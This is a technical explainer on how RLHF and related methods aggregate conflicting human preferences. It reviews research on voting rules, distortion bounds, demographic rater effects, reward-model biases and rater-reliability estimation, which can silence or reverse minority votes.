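Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues say this treats the size of the majority as noise. It also changes the voting rule, because every P(y over z) in the derivation becomes 1 if y wins the majority vote and 0 if it loses. If the developer draws all alternatives equally often, the average over z becomes the share of other alternatives that y beats. Ranking options by this share is Copeland's rule, which counts the majority contests each option wins.

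In the necklace example, the short answer, which the 51% bloc prefers, now comes first because it wins both its contests. The compromise comes second. Because the short answer never loses in the training data, the fit would raise its reward without limit unless the developer capped the rewards or stopped early.

When only the winner of each pair is recorded, the majority's lead grows with the number of votes per pair. Take the earlier example, in which each vote goes to A with probability 0.55. With three randomly chosen raters per pair, A wins the majority vote 57% of the time, only slightly more than 55%. With 301 raters, A wins 96% of the time. A careful developer who pays for more votes per pair but records only the winner therefore magnifies A's lead before tuning starts.

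### The developer's choice of answers also decides who wins

Borda scores depend on which alternatives the developer draws. In the necklace example, the medium answer wins because every rater prefers it to the long answer. If long answers made up less than 2% of those compared, the medium answer would rarely be compared with one, and the short answer would win instead, even though no rater's preferences had changed.

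Shirali and colleagues looked for this effect in 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They estimated how much each political group valued each response option, then varied how often each option would come up in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions, or 20%, and the top option on 136. In half the cases, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. For one question, 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. When all options were equally common in comparisons, the Borda rule put "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it second or third. Average utility favoured "not at all likely". The 20% may not carry over to RLHF, because the utilities come from a statistical model of how people answer surveys, and survey options are not chatbot answers.

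Language models could make the problem worse because they often produce many near-copies of one answer, which has the same effect as drawing that answer more often. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours. The developer must decide how similar two answers have to be to count as close, and that choice can favour one side.

### How much average utility can pooling lose?

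Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far a tuned model can fall short of the utilitarian ideal. Their measure is distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility ÷ average utility achieved

A method's distortion is its worst result over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that users get half of what they could have had. Gölz and colleagues assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with the same β for everyone.

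When each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

Suppose β = 3 and 14% of people value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 86% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The small group almost always votes for the special answer, while the large group votes against it only slightly more often than for it, so it ties with every other answer at about 50%. The votes therefore don't show which answer is special, even though its average utility is 0.14, against 0.09 for the rest. If there are many answers, any method that uses only these votes will almost certainly miss it.

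Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this limit exactly. Without learning a reward, it searches for a policy that no rival kept equally close to the starting model would beat in more than half of comparisons. The policy with the highest average utility is one of those rivals, so the Nash policy gets at least half the votes against it. The logistic curve limits how much average utility can differ between two policies that split the vote, so the Nash policy's average utility can't be too much lower.

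RLHF has a weaker guarantee. Without a penalty, it puts all its probability on the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of the expression above. For large β, they prove that the distortion is at least about β, which is twice the lowest possible.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee (Nash learning) | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
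|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.66 | 2.75 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable raters make the guarantee worse because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how large a gap is.

When the policy can move only a limited distance from its starting point, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. The proof uses three answers, a, b and c. Nearly everyone loves c, mildly likes a and places no value on b, while a tiny minority values only b. Almost every comparison in the data involves c, so the rewards of a and b depend on how often each one beats c. But the starting model rarely produces c, and the limit prevents tuning from changing that, so the choice is effectively between a and b, which the raters almost never compared.

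With β = 10, the minority can be as small as two people in 10,000. The others choose c over both a and b so reliably that these two people's votes for b decide whether a or b beats c more often. If a and b each make up one in 25,000 of the compared answers, b gets the higher reward, and RLHF steers the model to b, even though its average utility is about 500 times lower than that of a.

### Is RLHF a decent utilitarian aligner after all?

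Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this exponential loss is not a basic property of RLHF. They attribute it to a mismatch between the answers that raters compare and the answers that the starting model gives. They also study RLHF with clipping, in which the developer caps the learned rewards. Let B be an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is proportional to β × B, ignoring logarithmic factors. When the two frequencies match, it is proportional to β, the best possible up to a constant.

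The two papers do not contradict each other, because Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, don't clip the rewards, and explicitly leave open what happens when the frequencies match. In the example with three answers, a and b are about 12,500 times rarer in the comparisons than in the starting model's output, so B is at least 9.4. Whether RLHF is decent in practice depends partly on where the comparisons come from. The mismatch stays small when raters judge the current model's own answers, but it may be large when a developer reuses comparisons of another model's answers.

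Neither paper rules out a consistent minority outweighing the majority, because both use one β for everybody. In that example the mismatch is zero because raters compare A and B, and the starting model gives each half the time. If people value their preferred answer at 1 and the other at 0, a model that always gives A achieves an average utility of 0.3 when 0.7 was available, a distortion of 2.33. Nash learning without a penalty would also choose A every time, since A wins 55% of comparisons. For β = 3 it guarantees a distortion of at most 1.66, but that guarantee fails when some raters are less consistent than others. If the majority's votes were close to coin flips, an even smaller minority could win, and the distortion would have no upper limit.

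Even low distortion would not rule out domination. If 70% of people want B and everyone is equally consistent and cares equally, always giving B yields the highest average utility. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the guarantee for Nash learning covers the population as a whole, not the groups within it. Their alternative extends the same guarantee to every group listed in advance, even if the groups overlap. Each group's outcome is compared with the best it could get from any single policy.

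They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and using other ratings to measure utility. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The improvement comes from giving different users different answers, which requires information about which groups each user belongs to. The method also still assumes a single β.

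### Counting only who won

Aouad and colleagues propose changing the loss used to fit the reward. The standard loss matches the size of each majority as closely as possible, but differences in raters' utilities distort those sizes. Their sign estimator chooses the reward whose ordering agrees with the most individual votes, regardless of how much the rewards differ. Developers can replace the usual loss with it without changing the rest of the pipeline.

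The sign estimator assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so for every person whose utilities differ from it in one direction, someone else's differ equally in the other. These differences cancel out, so two answers with the same average utility split the vote evenly, and an answer with a higher average gets more than half the votes. With enough data, the sign estimator therefore ranks answers correctly, while RLHF can still get the ranking wrong under the same assumption. If utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, the error in the sign estimator's weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data.

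Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on digital twins, which are simulated people calibrated to real ones, without forcing their preferences to be symmetric. They measured the angle between the estimated weights and the true population average, where 0° is perfect and 90° means no relation. The sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41°. The share of pairs on which the reward disagreed with the population's true preference fell from 12% to 8%. The version of *The Sign Estimator* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) adds tests on real human-feedback datasets and reports better predictions than both the standard method and several methods that model separate groups of users.

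However, the sign estimator does not fix the example that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it. With only two answers, the sign estimator and RLHF both favour whichever gets more than half the votes, so both pick the answer that 70% slightly prefer and 30% strongly oppose. The symmetry assumption fails there, as it will whenever a minority has much more at stake than everyone else. In the necklace example, if each answer can be given any score, the ordering that agrees with the most votes puts the short answer first. The sign estimator therefore does not favour compromise answers as the Borda rule does, and the 51% again decide the outcome.

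It does not help the inconsistent majority either. Aouad and colleagues' model has no separate consistency parameter, so a rater who chooses more reliably counts as caring more. By that standard the 30% minority should win, because its weight in average utility is 0.3 × 3 = 0.90 and the majority's is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

### Knowing which votes came from the same rater

All of the methods so far except Brodkey and colleagues' use anonymous votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that if there are at least two types of user, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from these votes. For example, an even split may come from indifferent raters or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences. Asking each rater about the same pair twice would show which.

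Their first method uses this idea to correct direct preference optimization. The share of raters who would choose A twice, minus the square of A's overall share of the vote, equals the variance of the raters' individual probabilities of choosing A. Dividing this by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate of how much the utility gap varies between people. The method then adjusts the predicted vote for that variation:

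predicted vote for A ≈ σ(average gap) + ½ × σ″(average gap) × variance of the gap

where σ″ is the curvature of the logistic function. The developer doesn't have to ask every rater every question twice. The training data can pair votes by the same person on two different prompts, and a model trained on such pairs estimates how often someone would choose A both times. In a small simulation with three types of user, standard direct preference optimization favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version moved towards the answers with the highest average utility.

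Like the sign estimator, the correction treats a rater's consistency, β, as strength of preference. In the running example, it would raise the fitted gap in favour of A from 0.20 to about 0.28, closer to 0.55, which is the true average if β does measure strength of preference. If the two groups actually care equally, using knowledge of who cast which vote has given the minority even more influence. To avoid this, a developer has to estimate each rater's β separately from what the rater values.

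With more information, a developer can learn the average exactly. Suppose that one rater of every type votes on each pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that they all choose A rather than all choosing B depend only on the sum of their utility gaps. The developer can therefore recover the average utility by fitting only the unanimous votes. But this means discarding every pair on which the raters disagree, which would be 61% of the pairs with one rater from each group in the running example. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any method that tunes the policy directly must ignore the disagreements if it is to learn the right policy.

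One experiment compared training on unanimous votes with training on anonymous votes, using the language model Llama-3-8B and simulated raters who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations. The reward model trained on unanimous votes agreed with the true average on 93.9% of test pairs, and the one trained on anonymous votes on 89.6%. For direct preference optimization, the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. This comparison excludes most of the cost of unanimous votes, because the simulation repeated the votes on each pair until all three raters agreed. Real raters would have to be paid for every round, and those who strongly disagree might never reach a unanimous vote.

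Shirali and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, training a separate reward model for each type of user and averaging the results. This uses all the data, but the developer has to know or infer each rater's type, and raters who vote more consistently will still look as if they care more. Halpern and colleagues mention that the time a rater takes to choose can also help indicate how strong the preference is. Developers would have to interpret it carefully, because people also take longer when reading in a second language.

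## Does the choice of raters change how a trained model behaves?

The previous section's example of a consistent minority outvoting a majority used invented votes. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tuned the same language models on ratings from real people in different demographic groups. The models behaved differently, but only by a few percentage points, and some routine decisions about how to process the ratings made more difference than who had given them.

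### Ratings of 1,761 answers about gender

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person saw five chatbot answers to prompts about gender, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". An uncensored model wrote the answers, sometimes with an instruction to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. Participants rated each answer on a five-point scale for toxicity, stereotypical bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings, with about three raters per answer. Raters disagreed at least slightly about 85% of the answers.

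The researchers then estimated how the ratings varied with each demographic trait while holding the others constant. The table lists the statistically significant differences. The last column is based on an assumed 50% chance that the comparison group agrees that an answer has the quality being rated.

| Quality | Group and comparison group | Odds ratio | Group's chance of agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
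| Toxicity | Men, compared with women | 0.82 | 45% |
| Stereotypical bias | Men, compared with women | 0.79 | 44% |
| Emotional awareness | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 1.27 | 56% |
| Emotional awareness | Black participants, compared with White | 1.44 | 59% |
| Sensitivity | Conservatives, compared with liberals | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sensitivity | Black participants, compared with White | 1.58 | 61% |
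| Helpfulness | Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | 0.59 | 37% |

Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. These percentages are differences in odds, so the gaps in ratings are smaller than they sound.

Most of the comparisons showed no significant difference. Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any quality, and neither politics nor ethnicity significantly affected toxicity ratings. The analysis covered 70 effects, so chance alone would produce three or four significant ones. Some of the seven effects in the table would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests, but the gap between men and women on toxicity would not.

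### The same models, tuned on different people's ratings

Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from two contrasting groups and tuned a separate model on each set with direct preference optimization. They repeated this with uncensored versions of seven open models, ranging from 1 to 14 billion parameters. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the tuned models' answers for toxicity from 0 to 1 and to classify each answer as emotionally aware or not.

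Models tuned on women's ratings were less toxic than models tuned on men's, by 0.035 on average. Models tuned on liberals' ratings gave emotionally aware answers 4.9 percentage points more often than models tuned on conservatives' ratings, and models tuned on White participants' ratings did so 4.6 points more often than models tuned on Black participants' ratings. (The paper's introduction gives the three differences as 3.4, 5.0 and 4.7 points.) Only the quality that the group had rated changed. For example, tuning on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

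Conservative and Black participants rated the answers higher for emotional awareness, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. Higher ratings alone wouldn't affect the training, because direct preference optimization uses only which of two answers was rated higher, and adding a point to every rating doesn't change that. The models may have scored lower because the groups ranked the answers differently, or because the more generous raters gave more answers the same top rating, which hides which one they preferred. Chance could also have contributed.

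The scores also depend on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. It agreed with two human experts 85% of the time on a sample of 50 answers, but Ali and colleagues did not ask members of each group to judge the tuned models. GPT-4o-mini might rate a model tuned on Black participants' ratings as less emotionally aware even if Black users would find it more so. The experiment is evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether each group got a model that suited it better.

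### How much does a group share?

Members of the same group often disagreed. For toxicity ratings, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants, and was 0.38 among both women and men. Group averages can differ even when group membership is a weak predictor of a person's opinions. For example, when a randomly chosen man and woman rate the same answer differently, the woman gives the higher toxicity rating about 53% of the time, according to the paper's estimates.

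No rater rated the same answer twice, so these ratings cannot show how much of the disagreement is noise. Five answers per person are also too few to estimate any one rater's consistency.

Small samples make the comparisons between tuned models less certain too. The study's 138 Black participants gave 690 ratings of emotional awareness, for answers from a pool of 1,761. An equally large sample of White participants' ratings would mostly cover different answers, so part of the difference between the two sets of models may come from which answers each group saw. Repeating the experiment with seven models doesn't remove this problem, since all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. A useful control would be to split the raters at random, tune a model on each half and measure how much the two models differ, but the paper doesn't report one.

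The prompts also limit the study's conclusions about groups. Men and women might be especially likely to disagree about hostile answers on gender but not disagree at all about recipes or code. Conservatives and liberals might differ more on immigration than they did on these prompts.

Other studies disagree about how much demographics matter. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the preferable action in a range of scenarios. Every demographic group recorded was about equally likely to pick actions that showed a given psychological trait. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an earlier study by Orlikowski and colleagues of how people label toxic content. In that study, grouping people by one demographic trait at a time, such as age, predicted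 their labels no better than grouping them at random. The newer paper used the same data and found that combinations of traits did help. A category like "women" may be too coarse to be useful, while "young, religious women with degrees" may be specific enough, but a panel needs many more raters to cover every such combination.

Ali and colleagues' results therefore support the modest claim that replacing one group of raters with another can shift a model's average behaviour by a few points on a topic where the groups differ. They don't justify treating women or conservatives as a bloc with a single reward. Most changes to a panel would replace only some of the raters. If the effect grew in proportion to a group's share, raising women from 50% to 60% of the raters would reduce toxicity by only 0.0035. But the effect may not be proportional, because tuning can turn a small lead in the votes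 into a large difference in behaviour.

### Processing the ratings mattered more

Ali and colleagues also tuned models on toxicity ratings from all the raters, varying how they combined or simplified those ratings. The table shows how much each version reduced toxicity compared with the untuned models.

| What the models learned from | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | 0.242 |
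| The average rating for each answer | 0.229 |
| Every rating, converted to three points | 0.225 |
| Every rating, converted to two points | 0.198 |
| The most common rating for each answer | 0.158 |
| One randomly chosen rating for each answer | 0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale reduced it 22% more than the binary one. These percentages compare one reduction with another, so they are not comparable to the differences of 3 to 5 points between groups. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the two differences are 0.084 and 0.044, compared with 0.035 between women's and men's ratings. The training algorithm had an even larger effect. When the researchers tuned models for toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimization reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group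 relative policy optimization reduced it by only 0.020.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses it. The other rows in the table suggest a slightly different explanation. Averaging also hides disagreement, since a 1 and a 5 become a 3, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. But averaging uses every rater's opinion, which majority voting often doesn't. If only two people rated an answer and they disagreed, there was no majority, and Ali and colleagues broke such ties at random. With about three raters per answer and five possible ratings, ties must have been common. This may be why majority voting did little better than picking one rating at random.

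The amount of data also varied. Requiring unanimity left only about 15% of the answers, which could explain most of that method's poor result. The binary version dropped neutral ratings, so it lost data as well as detail. Participants gave all their ratings on a five-point scale, and the researchers converted them to binary afterwards.

Lower toxicity also doesn't show that dissenting raters gained influence. If nearly everyone wants fewer insults, a method that learns more efficiently from the ratings will produce fewer insults whether or not it represents minorities. To test for that influence, researchers would have to check whether the raters overruled by majority voting prefer the model tuned on every rating.

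### Three simulated groups

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three well-defined groups of 20, which avoided the difficulty of loosely defined groups. One group preferred concise answers of 20 to 35 words, another detailed answers of 60 to 90 words, and the third technical, formal answers of 40 to 60 words. Together the raters made 971 comparisons on 20 prompts.

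The researchers first fitted one reward model to the pooled comparisons. They then tried an alternative they call preference-aware RLHF (PA-RLHF), which sorts the preferences into three clusters without using group labels and fits a separate reward model to each. They tested on raters left out of the training data, measuring accuracy as the share of comparisons in which the reward model's preference matched the rater's choice. They did not use the reward models to tune a language model.

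| Group | One reward model | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

The rise from 46.9% to 67.9% is large, but the starting point was no better than chance. A single reward model cannot match the preferences of groups that want conflicting things, though three reward models can come closer. This helps developers who can give each user a different model, but those who need one chatbot for everybody still have to decide how to combine the three rewards.

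The evidence that the gap narrowed is much weaker. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 243 comparisons, with 80, 96 and 67 from the three groups. In samples that small, a method that was equally accurate for all three groups would show an average gap of about 9 points by chance, almost as large as PA-RLHF's 9.6. A gap as large as the original 15.9 points would arise by chance about one time in ten. The group with the highest accuracy under one reward model also had the lowest under PA-RLHF.

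The three groups were the same size, yet Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the original gap to a majority dominating two minorities. The group they call the majority, Mode 1, seems to be the one with the most comparisons in the test set, probably from six raters. If so, it had only 14 raters in the training data, fewer than either of the others, so its advantage did not come from a larger share of the training votes.

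They also describe the simulation as noise-free, although the groups' internal consistency was only 80% to 85%. Because all three groups were about equally consistent, the experiment cannot show whether a consistent group outweighs an inconsistent one. It does show a single reward model failing when raters have sharply conflicting tastes, but the simulation's design nearly guaranteed that failure. The experiment also doesn't measure how often real raters form such groups, and the low agreement in Ali and colleagues' data suggests that broad demographic categories are a poor way to find them.

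### Whose opinions do existing reward models favour?

Another approach is to check whose opinions a finished reward model resembles. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven open reward models with 60 demographic groups, using the groups' answers to 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys.

For each question, Elle had the reward model score every answer option, then converted the scores into percentages as if the model were a population of respondents:

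share of option A = exp(r(A)) / sum of exp(r) over all options

The next step was to measure how far these shares were from a group's actual answers, counting a larger distance when the answers were further apart on the response scale:

alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. People with incomes below $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low. This order was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean an identical order). The correlation was highest for income groups, at 0.91, and much lower for ethnic groups, at 0.30. In the PRISM data, however, the choice of reward model affected alignment more than the choice of group did. Alignment with all respondents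 ranged from 0.73 for one reward model to 0.93 for another, where 1 is a perfect match.

The measure can make a reward model look closer to one group even when tuning would favour another group's answer. Suppose a yes-or-no question gets a reward of 0.2 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The formula turns these rewards into 55% yes and 45% no. A group in which 55% answer "no" then has an alignment of 0.90, while a group in which 80% answer "yes" has only 0.75. Yet tuning with a weak penalty would make an undecided chatbot say "yes" almost every time, as in the earlier example with a gap of 0.20.

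Nearly equal rewards can therefore make a model resemble whichever group is most divided. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) found this pattern in language models on the same Pew surveys. Earlier research had reported that these models best matched poorer people, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. These groups' answers were the closest to random choice among the income, ideological and religious groups, respectively. The finding concerns language models, but it could also explain part of Elle's ranking, especially the good match with low-income respondents.

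Even a real match between a reward model and a group's answers to the Pew survey would not show that the group's ratings caused it. The Pew respondents did not train these reward models, and one of the seven models, Starling, comes from a project that used AI feedback in place of human ratings.

A reward model can also get its leanings from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based models tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom. One developer had trained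 a model of each kind on the same preference data, yet the Gemma-based model ranked "Love" highest and the Llama-based model ranked "Freedom" highest.

Christian and colleagues found the same leanings in Gemma and Llama before any reward training. They also trained their own reward models on identical data and settings, and the difference persisted. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect, that reward models tend to score text from their own base model higher than other reward models do. This held among models trained on the same preference data, although the preference data also had an effect.

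If a reward model favours the opinions of a particular group, the cause could be its raters, its base model or how researchers measured the match. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers have to change the ratings while keeping the base model fixed, as Ali and colleagues did, or estimate the result of doing so.

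## Can unreliable raters be corrected without silencing a minority?

A developer can estimate each rater's reliability from the votes alone, then give careless raters less weight. Most methods for this assume that all raters share one reward. If a minority wants something different, these methods can misclassify its members as incompetent, and some then count their votes as evidence for the answers they rejected.

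### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The standard approach comes from Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 paper, *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their model assumes that every question has a correct but unrecorded answer and that each rater has their own fixed error rates. For questions with two possible answers, the simplest version gives each rater a single accuracy.

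The algorithm starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's choices. It estimates each rater's accuracy against that guess, uses the accuracies to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Suppose three raters have estimated accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%. If the first picks A and the other two pick B, the odds in favour of A are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the first rater outweighs the other two.

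The developer can estimate raters' accuracy from how often they agree. If they make their mistakes independently, the first rater in this example agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and those two agree with each other 52% of the time. These three figures determine all three accuracies, except that accuracies of 10%, 40% and 40% would produce the same figures. The developer therefore has to assume that raters are mostly right.

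A minority with its own values violates two of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but members of the minority differ from the majority on the same questions. It also assumes that each question has only one correct answer, so it can only treat their differing votes as errors.

### One shared reward and one β per rater

RLHF needs a score for each answer, so later methods combine this idea with the Bradley–Terry model. In Crowd-BT, for example, each rater has a fixed chance of reporting the opposite of what the Bradley–Terry formula would produce. A rater with a 25% chance of reversal makes mistakes a quarter of the time even when one answer is far better. Multiplying the reward gap by each rater's β is often more realistic, because mistakes then become rarer as the gap grows. Even a rater with β = 0.5 picks the better answer 95% of the time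 when the gap is 6.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate the shared rewards and every rater's β together. They let β run from 1, for a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula, through 0, for someone who clicks at random, to −1, for an adversary who tends to pick the worse answer. Fitting everything at once is difficult because the rewards and the β values multiply each other, so they use a mathematical device (Pólya–Gamma augmentation) that replaces the logistic curve with a series of simpler quadratic problems. The algorithm has three steps:

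1. For each vote, take the current reward of the winner minus that of the loser, d, and calculate a weight κ = tanh(βd/2) / (2βd). The weight is 1/4 when βd is zero and shrinks as βd moves away from zero.
2. Hold the rewards fixed and update each rater's β to the sum of d over her votes, divided by twice the sum of κd².
3. Hold the β values fixed and find the best rewards by solving a set of linear equations.

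The algorithm alternates between the second and third steps until their results settle, then recalculates the weights and starts again. It also keeps rescaling the rewards, because doubling every reward and halving every β would leave the predictions unchanged. The second step matters most for minorities. d is negative whenever a rater chooses the answer with the lower current reward, so a rater who usually does this gets a negative β.

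### When does the joint fit work?

Shejole and colleagues prove that the algorithm's fit never gets worse from one round to the next and converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve it. They also prove that the solution to each round's quadratic problem is close to the best possible, with an error that depends on how well a single reward and one β per rater can fit that problem. Neither result guarantees that the algorithm finds the true rewards.

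The conditions for the second result are demanding. The number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of raters times the number of items. In the larger of the paper's two real datasets, that product is about 37 million, but there are only 250,249 comparisons. The proof also assumes that every reward is within 0.1 of zero, so even a rater with β = 1 picks the better item at most 55% of the time.

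The practical results don't depend on the proof. In the larger dataset, raters said which of two people looked older, and the researchers checked the resulting ranking against actual ages. The new method ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for the Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, it scored 69.59%, compared with 68.04% for Bradley–Terry and 70.02% for Crowd-BT. The gains are small, partly because the creators of the age dataset had already removed raters who failed test questions.

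Modelling reliability helped much more when Shejole and colleagues added artificial spammers to the age data, until spammers made up 44% of the raters. Some clicked at random, some always favoured one side of the screen and some deliberately gave wrong answers. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model performed much worse with the spammers added, while the new method and similar ones still performed well. But age and reading level have external answer keys, so these tests show that the method can handle bad raters, not how it treats people who disagree about what is good.

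### Trust, ignore or reverse

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to training simulated robots. It uses a neural network for the reward and gives each source of comparisons a trust value. Trust rises when a source's votes agree with the current reward, moves towards zero when they look random, and turns negative when they consistently oppose the reward. Training still uses the votes of a source with negative trust, but reverses them.

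This raises the problem of the 10%, 40% and 40% accuracies again. Reversing the reward and every trust value leaves the predictions unchanged, but a robot trained on the reversed reward would do the opposite of what it should. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with zero reward for everything and equal trust in every source. The first update is then close to an ordinary pooled fit, so the larger side determines the direction of the reward, and later updates reinforce it.

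They tested this with simulated sources, using 200 random starts for each mix:

| Sources | Runs that found the right direction |
|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% |

The boundary was just as sharp with ten sources. The method found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable sources outnumbered adversarial ones, performed near chance when the numbers were equal, and failed when adversarial sources were the majority.

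Reversal works very well when most sources are reliable. With one adversary among four sources, the method succeeded about 85% of the time on a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole. The best rival method succeeded roughly half as often, and a standard method that weights all sources equally stayed near zero. In a walking task with only 500 comparisons, replacing a random source with an adversarial one raised the score from 263 to 533, because an adversary's consistent answers are informative once reversed.

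The method sensibly counts a saboteur's strongest preferences as strong evidence for the other side, but it would do the same to people who sincerely want the opposite of what the majority wants. Hosseini and colleagues created their adversaries by reversing the true reward, and sincere dissenters of this kind would vote in exactly the same way.

### How correction reverses a minority

Suppose that 80% of raters prefer the short answer to the necklace question and choose it with probability 0.731. The other 20% prefer the long answer and choose it with the same probability. The short answer gets 63.9% of the votes, and a pooled fit gives it a reward 0.57 higher than the long answer's. If everyone cares equally, so that each rater's reward gap is 1 in favor of their preferred answer, the true average gap is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the pooled fit is nearly right.

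If each rater has a separate β, with the largest fixed at 1 to set the scale, the best fit gives the majority β = 1 and the minority β = −1, and the gap rises to 1.0. Starting from the pooled reward with every β at 1, just one use of Shejole and colleagues' update formula gives the majority a β of 1.67 and the minority −1.67, which become 1 and −1 after rescaling.

Deleting the minority's votes would also give a gap of 1.0, but when they are reversed, each vote for the long answer counts in favor of the short one. If the untuned model gave each answer half the time and the developer tunes it with a penalty of τ = 0.5, the share of long answers falls from 24% to 12%.

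The effect is worse on prompts where the majority has no preference. Suppose the dataset also includes a few prompts where the 80% are indifferent to length and the 20% still want long answers. The pooled fit correctly favours the long answer by 0.19. With the minority's β at −1, the fit favours the short answer by the same amount, although nobody prefers it. With τ = 0.1, the tuned model would then give the short answer 86% of the time.

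Forbidding negative β values stops the reversal, but the minority's β then falls to 0, so its ratings no longer count at all. The table compares these options with fitting a separate reward for each group and averaging the two, weighted by group size. A positive number means the short answer scores higher.

| Method | Minority's β | Gap when the majority wants short answers | Gap when the majority is indifferent |
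|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, every β fixed at 1 | 1 | 0.57 | −0.19 |
| One reward, any β allowed | −1 | 1.0 | 0.19 |
| One reward, no negative β | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Separate rewards, averaged | 1 | 0.6 | −0.2 |

Real minorities rarely oppose the majority on everything, which gives them some protection. If the 20% agree with everyone else on nine prompts out of ten, their β is about 0.85, and the gap on the disputed prompts is 0.63, only slightly above the pooled figure. Their β falls to 0 if they disagree on half the prompts, and below 0 if they disagree on more. The danger is therefore greatest in a narrow dataset, such as one where every prompt concerns the same controversy.

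More flexible models of reliability can remove that protection. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues point to methods that let β vary with the type of prompt, as in *The Expertise Problem*. This captures expertise well, but if the minority disagrees on only one topic, its members can now get β = −1 on that topic, where their votes matter most, and β = 1 on all others.

### Reliability by demographic group

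In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let β depend on a rater's characteristics, such as age or gender. They interpret a β of zero or less as a sign of non-expert or even adversarial behaviour. A demographic group could therefore receive a negative β because its members have different tastes.

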